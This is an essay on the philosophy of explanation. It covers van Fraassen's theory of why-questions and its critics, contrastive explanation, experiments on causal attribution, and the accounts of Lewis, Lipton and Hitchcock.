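People do answer "Why is the tower so high?" with "So that its shadow will reach the terrace", just as they say that blood circulates to carry oxygen. Whether a good answer mentions the shadow can therefore depend on the context. But the story gives no context in which the shadow's length, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics explain the height by themselves, and that derivation was the problem for the D-N model. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, concedes that van Fraassen didn't solve the problem in that form and says that he reinterpreted it.

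### A question for every answer

Kitcher and Salmon (1987), in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, argue that the trouble with R goes far beyond shadows. They think that van Fraassen has the best available theory of the pragmatics of explanation, but they deny that context can do the whole job. Their argument, with a formal construction that Kitcher published in 1989 and Cani quotes, goes as follows:

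1. By van Fraassen's definition, a proposition A is relevant to a why-question exactly if A bears R to the topic and contrast class.
2. The definition puts no condition on R. Formally, a relation is just a set of pairs, so any set of pairs will do.
3. Take any two truths, A and B. Let B be the topic, let the contrast class X contain only B and not-B, and let R contain a single pair, which links A to this topic and contrast class: R = {⟨A, ⟨B, X⟩⟩}.
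4. If the people in the context accept B, and nothing they accept rules out A, the question arises, and "because A" is the only direct answer to it.

Let B be "the radiator cracked" and A be "Canberra is the capital of Australia". The topic is true, the one alternative is false, and a true proposition bears R to them, so all the presuppositions hold. There is therefore a question whose correct answer is that the radiator cracked because Canberra is the capital of Australia.

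Van Fraassen could say that this is a direct answer but a terrible one, since learning about Canberra doesn't make the crack any more probable. However, his rules for evaluating answers don't exclude every bad answer. The shadow would get the highest rating because, together with the angle of the sun and some geometry, it implies that the pole is 100 feet high and rules out all the alternatives. If the shadow counts as relevant under R, nothing later in the theory will exclude it.

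Kitcher and Salmon also give an example with a more natural question. Why did John F. Kennedy die on 22 November 1963, rather than on some other date? Let the relevance relation R be astral influence. An astrologer answers by accurately describing where the stars and planets stood on the day Kennedy was born, and uses astrological theory to derive the date of his death. Kitcher and Salmon say that, given twentieth-century science, we should reject the question because astral influence isn't a genuine relevance relation, but they think van Fraassen has no grounds for doing so.

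### What accepted science rules out

In *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (*Midwest Studies in Philosophy*, 1993), Lloyd and Anderson reply that van Fraassen does have grounds for rejecting such questions. Building on work by Alan Richardson, they cite his statement in *The Scientific Image* that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". On their reading, accepted science first limits which factors can be relevant, and the questioner's interests then select from those. Accepted science doesn't include astrology, so van Fraassen would reject the Kennedy question too. Lloyd and Anderson add that Kitcher and Salmon quote the same passage but apply it only to evaluating answers, which is pointless when everyone wants to reject the question.

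It isn't clear that van Fraassen meant the sentence as a condition on R. It sums up his review of theories of causation, and he doesn't repeat it when he defines why-questions. When he discusses R, he allows a witch's spell as the right kind of reply to the question about the warped conductor and relies on the evaluation of answers to rule it out. Evaluation can rule out the spell because accepted science implies that no witch cast one, but it can't rule out the appeal to the planets in the same way, since astronomers agree with the astrologer about where they were. So Lloyd and Anderson's defence needs the condition to apply to R itself, and in that case van Fraassen shouldn't have allowed the spell as the right kind of reply.

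Another way to reject the Kennedy question needs no extra condition. If "astral influence" means a real influence of the stars on the date of someone's death, and accepted science implies that no such influence exists, then no truth bears R to the topic. One of the question's presuppositions then fails, so the question doesn't arise. But Lloyd and Anderson point out that science has to be in a fairly strong position to imply this. This reply also doesn't help with the radiator and Canberra, where R is just a list with one stipulated entry.

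Lloyd and Anderson illustrate their own reading with three people looking at a study of smoking and lung cancer. In one group of subjects, only one person developed the disease. Bill asks why that person did and the others didn't, and he wants an answer in terms of smoking history. Jane accepts a biomedical theory on which smoking matters, so she answers that the subject smoked two packs a day for twenty years. Dick firmly believes that smoking has nothing to do with lung cancer, because his tarot card reader told him so. That belief doesn't entitle him to reject the question, so he can say at most that he doesn't know the answer. He could reject the question if he justifiably held a scientific theory on which smoking was irrelevant.

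This rules out astrology and tarot, but it also means that a relevance relation is genuine because accepted science recognises it. The theory of why-questions describes how a question selects one of the relations that science offers, but not what makes those relations explanatory. A community that accepted astrology could then explain the date of Kennedy's death by the planets. Cani sees no difficulty in that, and van Fraassen is willing to say that Newton had an explanation of the tides even though his theory is false. Hempel and Oppenheim, who required true premises, would say that the astrologers never had an explanation.

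For Kitcher and Salmon, this leaves van Fraassen with a dilemma. Either he puts no limits on R and anything can explain anything, or he sets limits that prevent this and must admit that some theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the observable phenomena. As a constructive empiricist, he denies that they do. He thinks science aims at theories that fit what we can observe, whether or not they are true of what we can't.

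Lloyd and Anderson answer that realists are in no better position in practice. Kitcher and Salmon themselves reject astral influence by appealing to the science of their day, which is all they can appeal to. A realist and a pragmatist who accept the same theories will reject the same questions, give the same explanations and rate them the same way.

That reply works well against astrology but less well for the flagpole. The length of a shadow is a legitimate physical quantity, and accepted optics relates it to the height of the pole by an equation that can be solved for either one. To exclude the shadow as an explanation of the pole's height, accepted science would have to include the fact that the pole produces the shadow by blocking the light, and not the reverse. Most scientists would say that it does. But then the direction of explanation comes from scientific knowledge of causes, as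 Kitcher and Salmon had been saying.

### Two ways for interests to matter

Two claims about interests are easily confused in this dispute. The first is that our interests determine which explanandum we choose, and the second is that they also determine what explains it once we have fixed it.

The first claim is hard to deny. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a driver dies in a crash at a bend in the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. The physician is explaining how a human body came to die and the carriage-builder is explaining how a vehicle came to crash, so they are answering different questions.

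The planner and the carriage-builder are a better test, since both explain why the car crashed rather than getting round the bend. Van Fraassen says their answers can't simply be combined, because each varies what the other holds fixed. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and says the driver would have been safe if he could have seen round the corner. The carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and says the driver would have been safe with better brakes.

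But both statements may be true, and the planner could investigate the brakes if he wanted to. His interests lead him to look at the shrubbery, but they don't make it a cause of the crash. If the driver was asleep, the planner is wrong. The example therefore supports only the first claim.

Hempel could accept the first claim without the second. He insisted that nobody can explain "the aurora" until they have said which fact about it they mean, and people may choose that fact for any reason. On his account, whether an argument then explains the fact depends on logic, laws and the truth of the premises. But the flagpole example shows that a standard can be independent of our interests and still be wrong. Hempel's conditions allow the length of the flagpole's shadow to explain the flagpole's height.

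Salmon could accept it too. In his later theory, we explain an event by tracing the causal processes and interactions that led to it. His test for a causal process is whether it can carry a mark. If a car scrapes its fender on a stone wall, the scrape stays with the car, but if only the car's shadow passes over the wall, the shadow changes shape briefly and then recovers. The result of this test doesn't depend on who is asking or why. In the flagpole case, light travels past the pole to the ground, but no causal process runs from the shadow to the pole.

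James Woodward, in *Making Things Happen* (2003), asks what would happen to one quantity if someone intervened only on another. If we extend the pole to 120 feet and the sun stays where it was, the shadow grows to 90 feet. If we lengthen the shadow by making the ground slope away from the pole, the pole is still 100 feet tall. We choose which quantities to ask about, but that choice doesn't affect whether changing the shadow changes the pole.

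Van Fraassen objects to any account that relies on what would have happened. He imagines a fuse leading into a barrel of gunpowder. One person says if Tom lit the fuse, there would be an explosion. Another, who knows how careful Tom is, says there would be no explosion, because Tom would have disconnected the fuse first. Each is right, given what they hold fixed. Van Fraassen concludes that such statements depend on the speaker's context. Because science doesn't, he argues, it neither contains nor implies them, except for some limiting cases that are of no use for explanation.

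But the two speakers stop disagreeing once they explain what they mean. One is talking about a fuse that Tom lights while it is still connected, and the other about what Tom would do before lighting it. Context determines which of these the sentence expresses, but it doesn't affect whether gunpowder explodes when a burning fuse reaches it. So the example supports only the first claim, that interests help to fix the question.

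Van Fraassen could still point out, correctly, that the equation for the flagpole also supports the statement that if the shadow were 90 feet long under the same sun, the pole would be 120 feet high. So the equation alone can't give Woodward his asymmetry. He gets it from what happens to the pole's height when somebody changes the shadow without touching the pole, which anyone can test by reshaping the ground where the shadow falls.

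We can read van Fraassen as holding either of the two claims. If R can be any relation, he holds the second in its strongest form, and Kitcher and Salmon's construction refutes him. If accepted science limits R, he holds the much weaker claim that people choose, according to their interests, among factors that are already relevant by scientific standards.

### Selecting from an objective whole

Once the relevance relation R has limits, van Fraassen's view is not far from that of philosophers who think an objective body of facts lies behind every explanation and context selects part of it.

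David Lewis held in *Causal Explanation* (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. Van Fraassen, discussing Lewis's earlier theory of causation, uses the example of Lewis waking up when his alarm clock goes off at seven. Lewis wouldn't have woken then if the alarm hadn't sounded, but he also wouldn't have woken if he hadn't gone to sleep the night before, and it would be odd to say that he woke up because he had gone to sleep. A defender of Lewis can reply that both events belong to the causal history of his waking, and that "because" picks out whichever one matters in the conversation. Van Fraassen accepts this reply up to a point, since he thinks everyone has to allow that much dependence on context.

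Evolutionary biologists choose among causes in the same way when they explain why the Irish elk died out. Sexual selection favoured males with huge antlers, which were a burden in the places where the elk lived. The animals' speed, hoof size and food supply also belong to the causal history, since small differences in any of them might have saved the species, but biologists mention the antlers because they stand out.

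Peter Railton's ideal explanatory text would set out everything relevant to why something happened, including its causes and the derivation of the laws involved from deeper theory. Nobody ever writes out such a text. In passages that Lloyd and Anderson quote, Railton says that a statement carries *explanatory information* to the extent that it would help someone who hadn't seen the text to answer questions about what is in it. The owner of the car learns something about the text for the cracked radiator from "There was a frost", and would learn more from a metallurgist's report. Railton therefore replaces a sharp line between explanations and non-explanations with a scale. He admits that he has no satisfactory measure of this information, and that we often can't tell how much of it an explanation carries, because we don't know the whole text.

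Both accounts handle the cases in this dispute easily. The shadow isn't in the causal history of the flagpole, so no choice of question can select it. The Chevalier's vow, if he made one, is in the causal history of the tower, and it belongs in the answer to a question about his motives. The position of the planets in 1917, when Kennedy was born, doesn't help explain why he died on one date rather than another, and Canberra isn't part of what happened to the radiator.

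Lewis's account has more trouble with explanations that don't seem to trace causes. One example is explanation by Pauli's exclusion principle, which limits the states that particles can be in at the same time. Van Fraassen uses laws of this kind to object to Salmon's causal theory. Railton's text has room for them, but only because it includes whatever is relevant, so he still has to say what relevance is. Salmon, who adopted the idea of the text, held that relevance is objective and that only salience, or which relevant facts to mention, depends on context.

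Lloyd and Anderson doubt that the ideal text adds anything to the practice of explaining. If it is part of the theories scientists now accept, van Fraassen can include it in the background knowledge K. If it goes beyond those theories, nobody can consult it. They are right that it won't help anyone choose between two explanations today. But it lets a realist say that an explanation everyone accepted, such as one that relied on phlogiston, was wrong all along, and identify what it got wrong. A realist can also use it to explain why a given explanation is correct. According to Lloyd and Anderson, a constructive empiricist would treat that as one more why-question to reject.

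## How does the choice of explanandum change the right answer?

Realists and pragmatists can agree that people choose which fact to explain. A small change in that choice can turn a good answer into a bad one, even though the causes stay the same.

### Contrast

Willie Sutton spent decades robbing American banks. Alan Garfinkel, in *Forms of Explanation* (1981), retells the story of a priest who visits him in prison, hoping to reform him, and asks why he robs banks. Sutton replies that that's where the money is. (Sutton later wrote that a reporter had made the line up.)

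Sutton's reply is true, and it explains why he robs banks rather than grocery shops. But the priest wants to know why he robs banks rather than earning an honest living. The reply doesn't explain that, since the money is in the banks for everyone and most people don't rob them. Sutton takes for granted that he is going to rob something, which is what puzzles the priest.

Van Fraassen makes the same point with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve uneaten, but a bad one if the alternatives were the other fruits in the garden, since a pear would have satisfied his hunger just as well. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, also reads the question as asking why Adam, rather than Satan, ate the apple. He notes that the words "rather than the pear" suggest that Adam would have eaten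 only one of the two. If Adam meant to eat both and began with the apple because it was nearer, a correct answer must first correct that suggestion.

"Rather than" can also compare two separate cases. Smith and Jones could both have developed paresis, so to explain why Smith did and Jones did not, we have to apply the link between syphilis and paresis twice, once for each man. But only one person can win first prize in an essay competition, so to explain why Jones won it rather than Smith, we need to apply only once the rule that the best essay wins. Gijsbers calls the paresis case a *contrast of parallels* and treats it as two why-questions, each with its own pair of alternatives (he gets the disease or he doesn't). On this analysis, the engineer who asks why this conductor is warped rather than the one beside it is also asking two questions. This avoids the problem with van Fraassen's requirement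 that the other members of a contrast class be false, because the members of each class now exclude one another.

### Emphasis

In speech, people often mark the contrast by stressing a word. In *Contrastive Statements* (1972), Fred Dretske describes Clyde, a contented bachelor who learns that he will inherit a large sum if he marries by age thirty. He picks Bertha, an archaeologist who spends most of the year on digs abroad, because marrying her will hardly change his life.

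The answer to "Why did Clyde *marry* Bertha?" is that he wanted the inheritance. The answer to "Why did Clyde marry *Bertha*?" is that she is so rarely at home. If we swap the answers, both are wrong, because he could have got the money by marrying someone else, and Bertha's travels gave him no reason to marry at all. Yet both questions are about the same wedding, and Hempel's formula "why is it the case that p?" has the same p in both.

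Stressing a different word can also change whether a statement about what would have happened is true. "If Clyde hadn't *married* Bertha, he would have lost the inheritance" is true if they would otherwise have gone on as before. "If Clyde hadn't married *Bertha*, he would have lost the inheritance" is false if he would have found another bride in time. So anyone who explains an event by what would have happened without its causes still has to specify which alternative they mean.

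Stressing a word shows which part of the sentence is being contrasted but, unlike a full "rather than" clause, doesn't specify the alternatives. Someone who asks why Clyde married *Bertha* may be thinking of all the women he knew, or only of the other archaeologists on her digs. In the second case, her absences don't explain his choice, because the other archaeologists are away just as often.

### One pupil or the whole room

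In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), Elliott Sober imagines a room full of children who can all read at third-grade level, about the level of an eight-year-old. They can all read at that level because nobody was let into the room without passing a reading test. But the test doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children, can read at that level, because it didn't teach him anything. To explain that, we need to know about his parents and teachers.

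Suppose that 100 children apply, and 40 of them, including Sam, can read at the required level. The test admits only those 40 to the room, whereas all 100 would be there without it. The test therefore determines whether everyone in the room can read, but Sam and the other 39 can read either way.

The two questions have different answers, even though everyone in the room can read if each of the 40 children can. The 40 separate histories together explain why each of these children can read, but not why there is nobody in the room who can't. This is again a difference of contrast, though the wording barely shows it. The alternative to the fact about the room is that other children had got in, while the alternative to the fact about Sam is that he had not learned to read.

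We can also infer that Sam reads at third-grade level from the fact that everyone in the room does and Sam is in the room. That is a good reason to believe he can read, so it answers an evidence-seeking question, as the barometer does for the storm.

Sober uses the classroom example as an analogy for natural selection. An antibiotic kills the susceptible bacteria in a dish, which explains why the survivors are all resistant. It doesn't explain why a particular bacterium is resistant, which is due to inheritance or mutation. Karen Neander objected in 1988 that selection does more than an admission test does. When selection makes a trait common, it also raises the chance that a later mutation will build on that trait, so it helps explain how complicated traits came to exist. Her objection applies to selection over many generations, but not to the classroom, where the test has no influence on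 what anyone learns.

### How much detail

"A stone hit it" explains why a window broke, but not why it broke into nine long splinters that spread from the upper left corner, because a stone can break a window in many ways. To explain that pattern, we also need the point of impact, the speed of the stone and perhaps a flaw in the glass.

Gijsbers gives a rule for when an answer to one question also answers another. Let P and P′ be two facts, and Q and Q′ their foils. The question why P is true rather than Q is then no harder than the same question about P′ and Q′ exactly when

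P′ → P and Q → Q′

In his example, whatever explains why he went to *Candide* rather than reading a book also explains why he went to a play rather than reading a book, because *Candide* is a play.

Let P be "the window broke", with the foil Q "it stayed whole", and let P′ be "the window broke in this pattern". If the foil for P′, Q′, is any outcome other than this pattern, both conditions hold, so an explanation of the pattern also explains why the window broke. But people who ask about the pattern usually take the breakage for granted, so their Q′ is "it broke in some other pattern". The second condition then fails, because a window that stayed whole did not break in another pattern. The flaw in the glass may therefore explain why the cracks ran to the left without explaining why there were any cracks.

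Garfinkel thinks detail can spoil an answer even where the rule holds. A rabbit lives in a field full of foxes. One afternoon it passes too close to a fox, which eats it. The encounter explains why this fox ate the rabbit at that time. But if the rabbit had avoided this fox, another would probably have caught it soon after. So if we ask why the rabbit got eaten rather than surviving, Garfinkel's answer is that there were so many foxes.

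By Gijsbers's rule, whatever explains why the rabbit was eaten by this fox rather than surviving also explains why it was eaten by some fox. Gijsbers expects an explanation to show what selected the actual outcome from the alternatives, and citing the encounter with the fox does that. Garfinkel also expects it to show what would have had to be different for the rabbit to live. Someone who hopes to save rabbits needs Garfinkel's answer, because moving one fox would have done very little.

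A why-question can also have an answer when a more detailed version of it has none. According to van Fraassen, for example, physics can explain why a uranium atom decayed but not why it decayed when it did.

### One event or a pattern

In 2010, western Russia had its hottest July on record. Randall Dole and colleagues concluded in 2011 that the heat wave was mainly natural in origin, caused by a high-pressure system that stayed over the region for weeks. Later that year, Stefan Rahmstorf and Dim Coumou estimated an 80% probability that the July record would not have occurred without climate warming, which they said contradicted the earlier result.

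Friederike Otto and colleagues argued in 2012, in *Reconciling two approaches to attribution of the 2010 Russian heat wave*, that Dole's group and Rahmstorf and Coumou did not really contradict each other. Dole's group had asked why temperatures that month rose so far above normal, while Rahmstorf and Coumou had asked why a month like that had become more likely. In simulations by Otto's group, the warming added little to the temperature of such a heat wave but made one of that size about three times as likely as in the 1960s.

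If July temperatures follow a bell curve, a July at least 2.33 standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 100 years. If the mean then rises by 0.43 standard deviations, a July at least that hot occurs about once in 35 years. The warming accounts for less than a fifth of the gap between a July at that threshold and the old mean, but it makes Julys at least that hot almost three times as frequent.

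"A high-pressure system stayed in place" is a good answer to why a particular July was so hot, but a poor answer to why such hot Julys have become more common, unless these systems have also become more common or longer-lasting.

### Do people's answers follow the question?

Psychologists have tested whether ordinary people adjust their answers in this way, mostly by varying the contrast. In 1989, Ann McGill studied how people explain choices. According to Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, people explaining why their roommate chose chemistry tend to mention something about the roommate, whereas people explaining their own choice tend to mention something about chemistry. McGill suspected that people take the question about the roommate to be why this person, rather than other students, chose chemistry, and the question about themselves to be why they chose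 chemistry rather than another subject. When she made the focus explicit, as in "Why did you in particular choose chemistry?", the difference became much smaller. Hilton's review doesn't give the effect size or sample size.

The difference between explaining oneself and explaining others is less general than psychologists believed. Malle, Knobe and Nelson, in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*, report that the difference averages zero across earlier studies once they correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. McGill may therefore have been explaining a bias that most situations don't produce. Her experiment on wording can still be sound, because it compares people's answers to two versions of a question about the same choice.

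Even small changes in wording can have this effect. "A few of the MPs went to the party" and "few of the MPs went to the party" can describe the same turnout. Hilton reports that when Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford asked people to continue such sentences after "because", people gave reasons for going when the sentence said "a few" (the MPs were still in town) and reasons for staying away when it said "few" (the party was boring).

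In *How contrast situations affect the assignment of causality in symmetric physical settings*, Beller and Bender (2015) asked 111 students at the University of Freiburg whether the fact that a piece of wood floats on water is "basically due to" the wood or the water. Some students first read that a piece of coal sinks in water, and others that the wood sinks in oil. An abstract version referred only to objects and liquids.

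| What students read first | Chose the wood | Chose the object (abstract version) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.4% | 76.3% |
| A different object sinks in the same liquid | 90.0% | 92.1% |
| The same object sinks in a different liquid | 33.3% | 5.7% |

Students in the first experiment had to choose one or the other. In a second experiment, 128 students explained why carbon dioxide stays down in air by marking a ten-centimetre line that ran from "the air" (0) to "the CO₂" (10). The average mark was 5.94 with no contrast, 6.45 for students who had read that helium rises in air, and 4.92 for those who had read that carbon dioxide rises in water. The two contrast groups differed reliably from each other, but neither differed reliably from the group with no contrast. The abstract version produced larger shifts. So the contrast still mattered when students could say "both", but less than in the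 first experiment.

Whether the students made a mistake depends on which question they were answering. Floating depends on the density of the wood relative to that of the water, and Beller and Bender say that, from a physical point of view, the two deserve equal weight whatever the contrast. But they also see good reasons for using the contrast. A reader may assume that the sentence about coal is there for a purpose. If the question is why this wood floats when coal sinks, "because of the wood" is correct, since the water is the same in both cases. However, that comparison wasn't in the printed question. The experiment shows that people readily take a contrast from the preceding sentence, but it can't show that they were right to do so.

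People also need a contrast when nobody supplies one. Hilton and Slugoski (1986), in *Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution*, proposed that people compare the event with what normally happens. A train crash may require a certain speed, a heavy load and a bent rail. If trains run safely at that speed with that load every day, people call the bent rail "the cause" and treat the speed and load as background.

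Hilton and Slugoski tested this with short descriptions that followed the same pattern. In one, Ralph trips over Linda while dancing, and both of them have such accidents with almost every partner. In another, Sally buys something at a supermarket, as almost everyone does there and as she does at almost every other supermarket. People attributed the dancing accident to something special about Ralph and something special about Linda. For Sally, they chose the option that nothing was special about her, the supermarket or the occasion. Since the descriptions had the same pattern, the difference had to come from people's existing knowledge that most dancers don't keep tripping and most shoppers buy something. The first of the two experiments showed that this knowledge affects how informative people find the details, and the second showed that informativeness predicts which cause they choose.

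Later work supports the idea that people fill in missing comparisons, but it has questioned whether normality is what guides them. Earlier experimenters had given people only four of the eight combinations of person, object and occasion that they needed to compare. Cheng and Novick (1990) supplied all eight, and people's answers then came very close to those of a standard statistical analysis. In a later paper, Cheng and Novick (1991) start from a *focal set*, the set of events that the context brings to mind. Within that set, they measure how much a candidate cause c changes the probability of the effect e:

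ΔP = Pr(e | c) − Pr(e | not-c)

Lightning strikes on some of the days when a forest might catch fire but not on others, so it can have a large ΔP. Oxygen is there every day, so there are no days without it to compare, and people treat it as a background condition. The focal set works much like a contrast class. This account also fits a result of Igor Gavanski and Gary Wells, cited by Hilton, that people who have to explain a normal state of affairs mention normal conditions, which contradicts the rule that people always pick out the abnormal condition.

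These findings leave open whether a new question changes what people believe about the causes or only what they think worth saying. Hilton tested this with an example in which a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. The obvious explanation is the hammer. When people learn that the blow was part of a routine factory test, they find "the hammer hit it" less informative, less relevant and a worse explanation, and a fault in the glass seems a better answer. But they believe as firmly as before that the watch broke because the hammer hit it. The new context changes the question from why the watch broke to why this watch broke when others pass the test.

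The distinction matters when people act on an explanation. In 1986, cold weather stiffened the rubber seals of a booster rocket on the space shuttle Challenger, and the shuttle was lost. The cold explains why it exploded on this launch and not on earlier ones, but if we ask what was wrong with the design, the answer is the seals. As Hilton points out, someone who cites the cold to explain why this launch failed still has every reason to redesign the seals.

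### Stating an explanandum

Before looking for an answer, it helps to write the question out in full:

1. State the fact as a complete sentence, with its time and place, and check that it is true.
2. Find the word you would stress and list what might have been there instead.
3. Decide how much detail matters. If the outcome had been slightly different, would you still be asking?
4. Decide whether you mean this occasion or a pattern, and one case or a whole group.
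5. Say what kind of reason you want, such as a cause, a motive or a function.

In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son, "Why is the porch light on?" The son sounds impudent when he replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb.

The fact to be explained is that the porch light is on this evening. The father would stress "on", so the alternative is that the light is off. If he stressed "porch", the alternatives would be other lights, and the answer might be that the hall bulb has burned out. He would ask the same question if the porch bulb were a little dimmer. He means this evening in particular, since a light that came on every evening might just have a timer. He also wants somebody's reason for having it on. His full question is "For what purpose does someone have the porch light on this evening, rather than off?", and "we're expecting company"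 answers it.

Now suppose that father and son are rewiring the house, and the father fears he has caused a short circuit. He uses the same words, but he wants a physical cause, and the alternative that worries him is that the current is bypassing the switch. From the son's reply, he learns that the current is going through the switch, which is what he needs to know.

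## What makes an answer to "why this rather than that?" correct?

Smith has paresis and Jones does not. Paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in few of them. Smith's syphilis seems to explain why he rather than Jones has paresis if Jones never had syphilis, but it doesn't if Jones had it too. Smith's medical history is the same in both cases, and in both syphilis was a cause of his paresis. So a correct answer to a contrastive question has to do more than cite a true cause.

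One simple proposal is to explain why P happened and point out that P ruled out Q. The philosopher Peter Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, calls this the *exclusion model* and rejects it, because Smith's illness did not prevent Jones from getting ill. The model also fails when the two outcomes could not both happen. Suppose Johnson wins a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why he won rather than Christie, if thin air suits Johnson better, but not why he won rather than Williams, if Williams is a high-altitude specialist too. But on the exclusion model, whatever explains why Johnson won rather than Christie must also explain why he won rather than Williams.

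### Lewis and the two invitations

David Lewis held that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. To explain why P happened rather than Q, he argued, we should cite something in P's causal history that would not have been in Q's if Q had happened instead. For example, he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him, and that invitation would have played no part in a trip to Oxford. He also wanted to see good friends in Melbourne, but that doesn't explain the choice, because he had good friends in Oxford too.

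Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited Lewis too. Monash's invitation then no longer seems to explain why Lewis went to Monash rather than Oxford. But it still passes Lewis's test, because it was a cause of his going to Monash and would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford. In the paresis case, Smith's syphilis likewise passes the test even if Jones also had syphilis, because Smith's syphilis could never have caused Jones's paresis.

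The test still gives wrong results if we ask about kinds of cause instead of particular causes. If both universities invited Lewis, the revised test correctly rules out the answer, because an invitation would have been a cause of his visit wherever he went. But suppose that only Monash invited him, and that he goes only where he is invited. If he had gone to Oxford, it would have been because Oxford had invited him, so the revised test rules out the answer here too, although it is a good one.

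Lewis could try to avoid this result with his own theory of such "if" statements. He held that if the present had been different, the past would have stayed the same until a small violation of the laws of nature just before the change. On that theory, if Lewis had ended up in Oxford, he would have arrived without an invitation, so the repaired test would accept the answer. Lipton finds it incredible that the laws of nature would have been different if anyone had done anything differently today. He also thinks the theory undermines Lewis's own example. If Lewis had written his letters and booked his tickets for Melbourne, then found himself in Oxford by a last-minute miracle, it is hard to see why his wish to see friends would have been a cause of his being there.

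### Lipton's difference condition

Lewis compares the history of P with a history of Q that never took place, whereas Lipton compares the actual histories of P and not-Q. Under his *difference condition*, an explanation of why P rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. Lipton took the idea from John Stuart Mill's method for discovering causes, in which we compare a case where the effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't and look for the difference.

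This condition gives the right answers so far. Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones had none, but not if Jones had it too. Monash's invitation explains the visit only if Oxford sent no invitation. The condition also accounts for two explanations of a famine in India. A peasant blames the drought, while a World Health Organization official blames the government for not storing enough food. The drought explains why India had a famine this year and not in other years, when the rains came. The lack of stored food explains why India had a famine when other countries with the same drought, but with food reserves, did not.

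Lipton admits that the condition is too simple. It doesn't define a counterpart. For example, Cambridge never invited Lewis, but that absence doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The condition also doesn't specify how to handle many differences, some of which favor opposite outcomes. And it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose, but there is no second thermometer whose history lacks a rise in temperature.

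To deal with the thermometer, Lipton distinguishes two kinds of foil. Some are *incompatible* with the fact (the mercury can't rise and fall at once), while others are *compatible* with it (Smith and Jones could both have had paresis). Lipton thinks a compatible foil is usually a surrogate. We want to know how Smith's past would have differed if he had not had paresis, but we can't observe that, so we compare him with Jones.

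The comparison also makes the question more definite. Smith could have avoided paresis by never catching syphilis, by being treated in time, or just by luck. When we compare him with Jones, we hold fixed whatever their histories have in common, including similarities we don't know about. If Jones also had untreated syphilis, we hold Smith's syphilis fixed and look for another difference. An incompatible foil narrows the question differently. Johnson could have lost the race in many ways, and "rather than Christie" picks out one of them.

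Lipton suggests adding this reasoning to the difference condition. If the mercury had fallen, the temperature would have fallen, so the rise in temperature made the difference even though there is only one thermometer. He calls the idea promising but does not develop it.

### Hitchcock and the odds between two outcomes

Christopher Hitchcock approaches contrast through probability. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, summarises his rule. We add to our background knowledge that exactly one of P and Q is true. Then A is relevant to why P rather than Q if and only if

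Pr(P | A, and exactly one of P and Q) ≠ Pr(P | exactly one of P and Q)

We can apply this rule to the paresis case. Suppose that one in ten people with untreated syphilis develops paresis, and that we know only that exactly one of Smith and Jones has it. The probability that Smith has it is then 1/2. It rises to 1 if we learn that Smith had syphilis and Jones didn't, but stays at 1/2 if we learn that both had syphilis. The rule gives the right answer in both cases, even though syphilis gives Smith only a one-in-ten chance of paresis.

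The example of the invitations is harder. Suppose we know that Oxford invited Lewis, that he will go to Oxford or Monash, and that he would be equally happy with either. We think there is an even chance that Monash invited him too. The probability that he goes to Monash is then 1/4, and it rises to 1/2 when we learn that Monash did invite him. The invitation is therefore relevant by Hitchcock's rule, but Lipton thinks it clearly fails to explain the choice when both universities sent one. Hitchcock's result has some merit, because Lewis would have gone to Oxford without Monash's invitation. But someone who asks about his choice probably already knows about both invitations. Mentioning Monash's then doesn't change the probability, which agrees with Lipton. As with van Fraassen's K(Q), whether the invitation is relevant depends on what we take as known.

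A probabilistic rule can also handle chance outcomes. Many philosophers accept that we can explain an outcome that was not bound to happen, but some of them deny that we can explain why it happened rather than something else. Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, argues that this position is untenable. Suppose a bent coin lands heads nine times out of ten, and it has just landed heads. If the bend helps to explain why the coin landed heads, it seems that it should also help to explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

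Hitchcock (1996), in *The role of contrast in causal and explanatory claims*, uses screening off to extend the probabilistic treatment to causal claims. Elsewhere, Hitchcock asks whether a golfer who slices her shot makes a hole-in-one less likely. The slice makes it less likely than if she had hit the ball squarely, but more likely than if she had not swung at all. He concludes that neither comparison is objectively correct, and that a causal claim is true or false only relative to a particular alternative.

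The answer to a why-question therefore has a contrast of its own. Gijsbers uses this to explain why extra information sometimes ruins an explanation. "This salt dissolved because a wizard had put a dissolving spell on it, and all salt under that spell dissolves" is a bad explanation because it suggests a contrast between salt under the spell and ordinary salt, which dissolves just as well. But suppose the wizard's apprentice drops a lump of the hexed salt into water, thinking it is silicon dioxide, and asks why it dissolves. "Because it's hexed salt" is now a good answer, since the contrast is between salt and silicon dioxide.

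### Complete answers with most causes unknown

Nobody knows why some people with untreated syphilis develop paresis and most do not. Yet "only Smith had syphilis" can seem a complete answer to why Smith rather than another man developed paresis. On Lipton's account, this is because the comparison removes every cause the two men share, known or not. He calls this "sufficiency on the cheap". A deductive-nomological explanation has to list enough conditions to guarantee the outcome, which is almost impossible for something like a trip to Melbourne, whereas a contrastive explanation only has to cite what made the difference.

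A longer list of causes might not contain the answer. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full deductive-nomological explanation. Many of the causes it lists also make the engine run, and removing one of those might leave him with a car that doesn't run at all. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, a derivation of the mercury's rise usually assumes that the glass stayed intact, so it can't explain why the mercury rose rather than breaking the glass.

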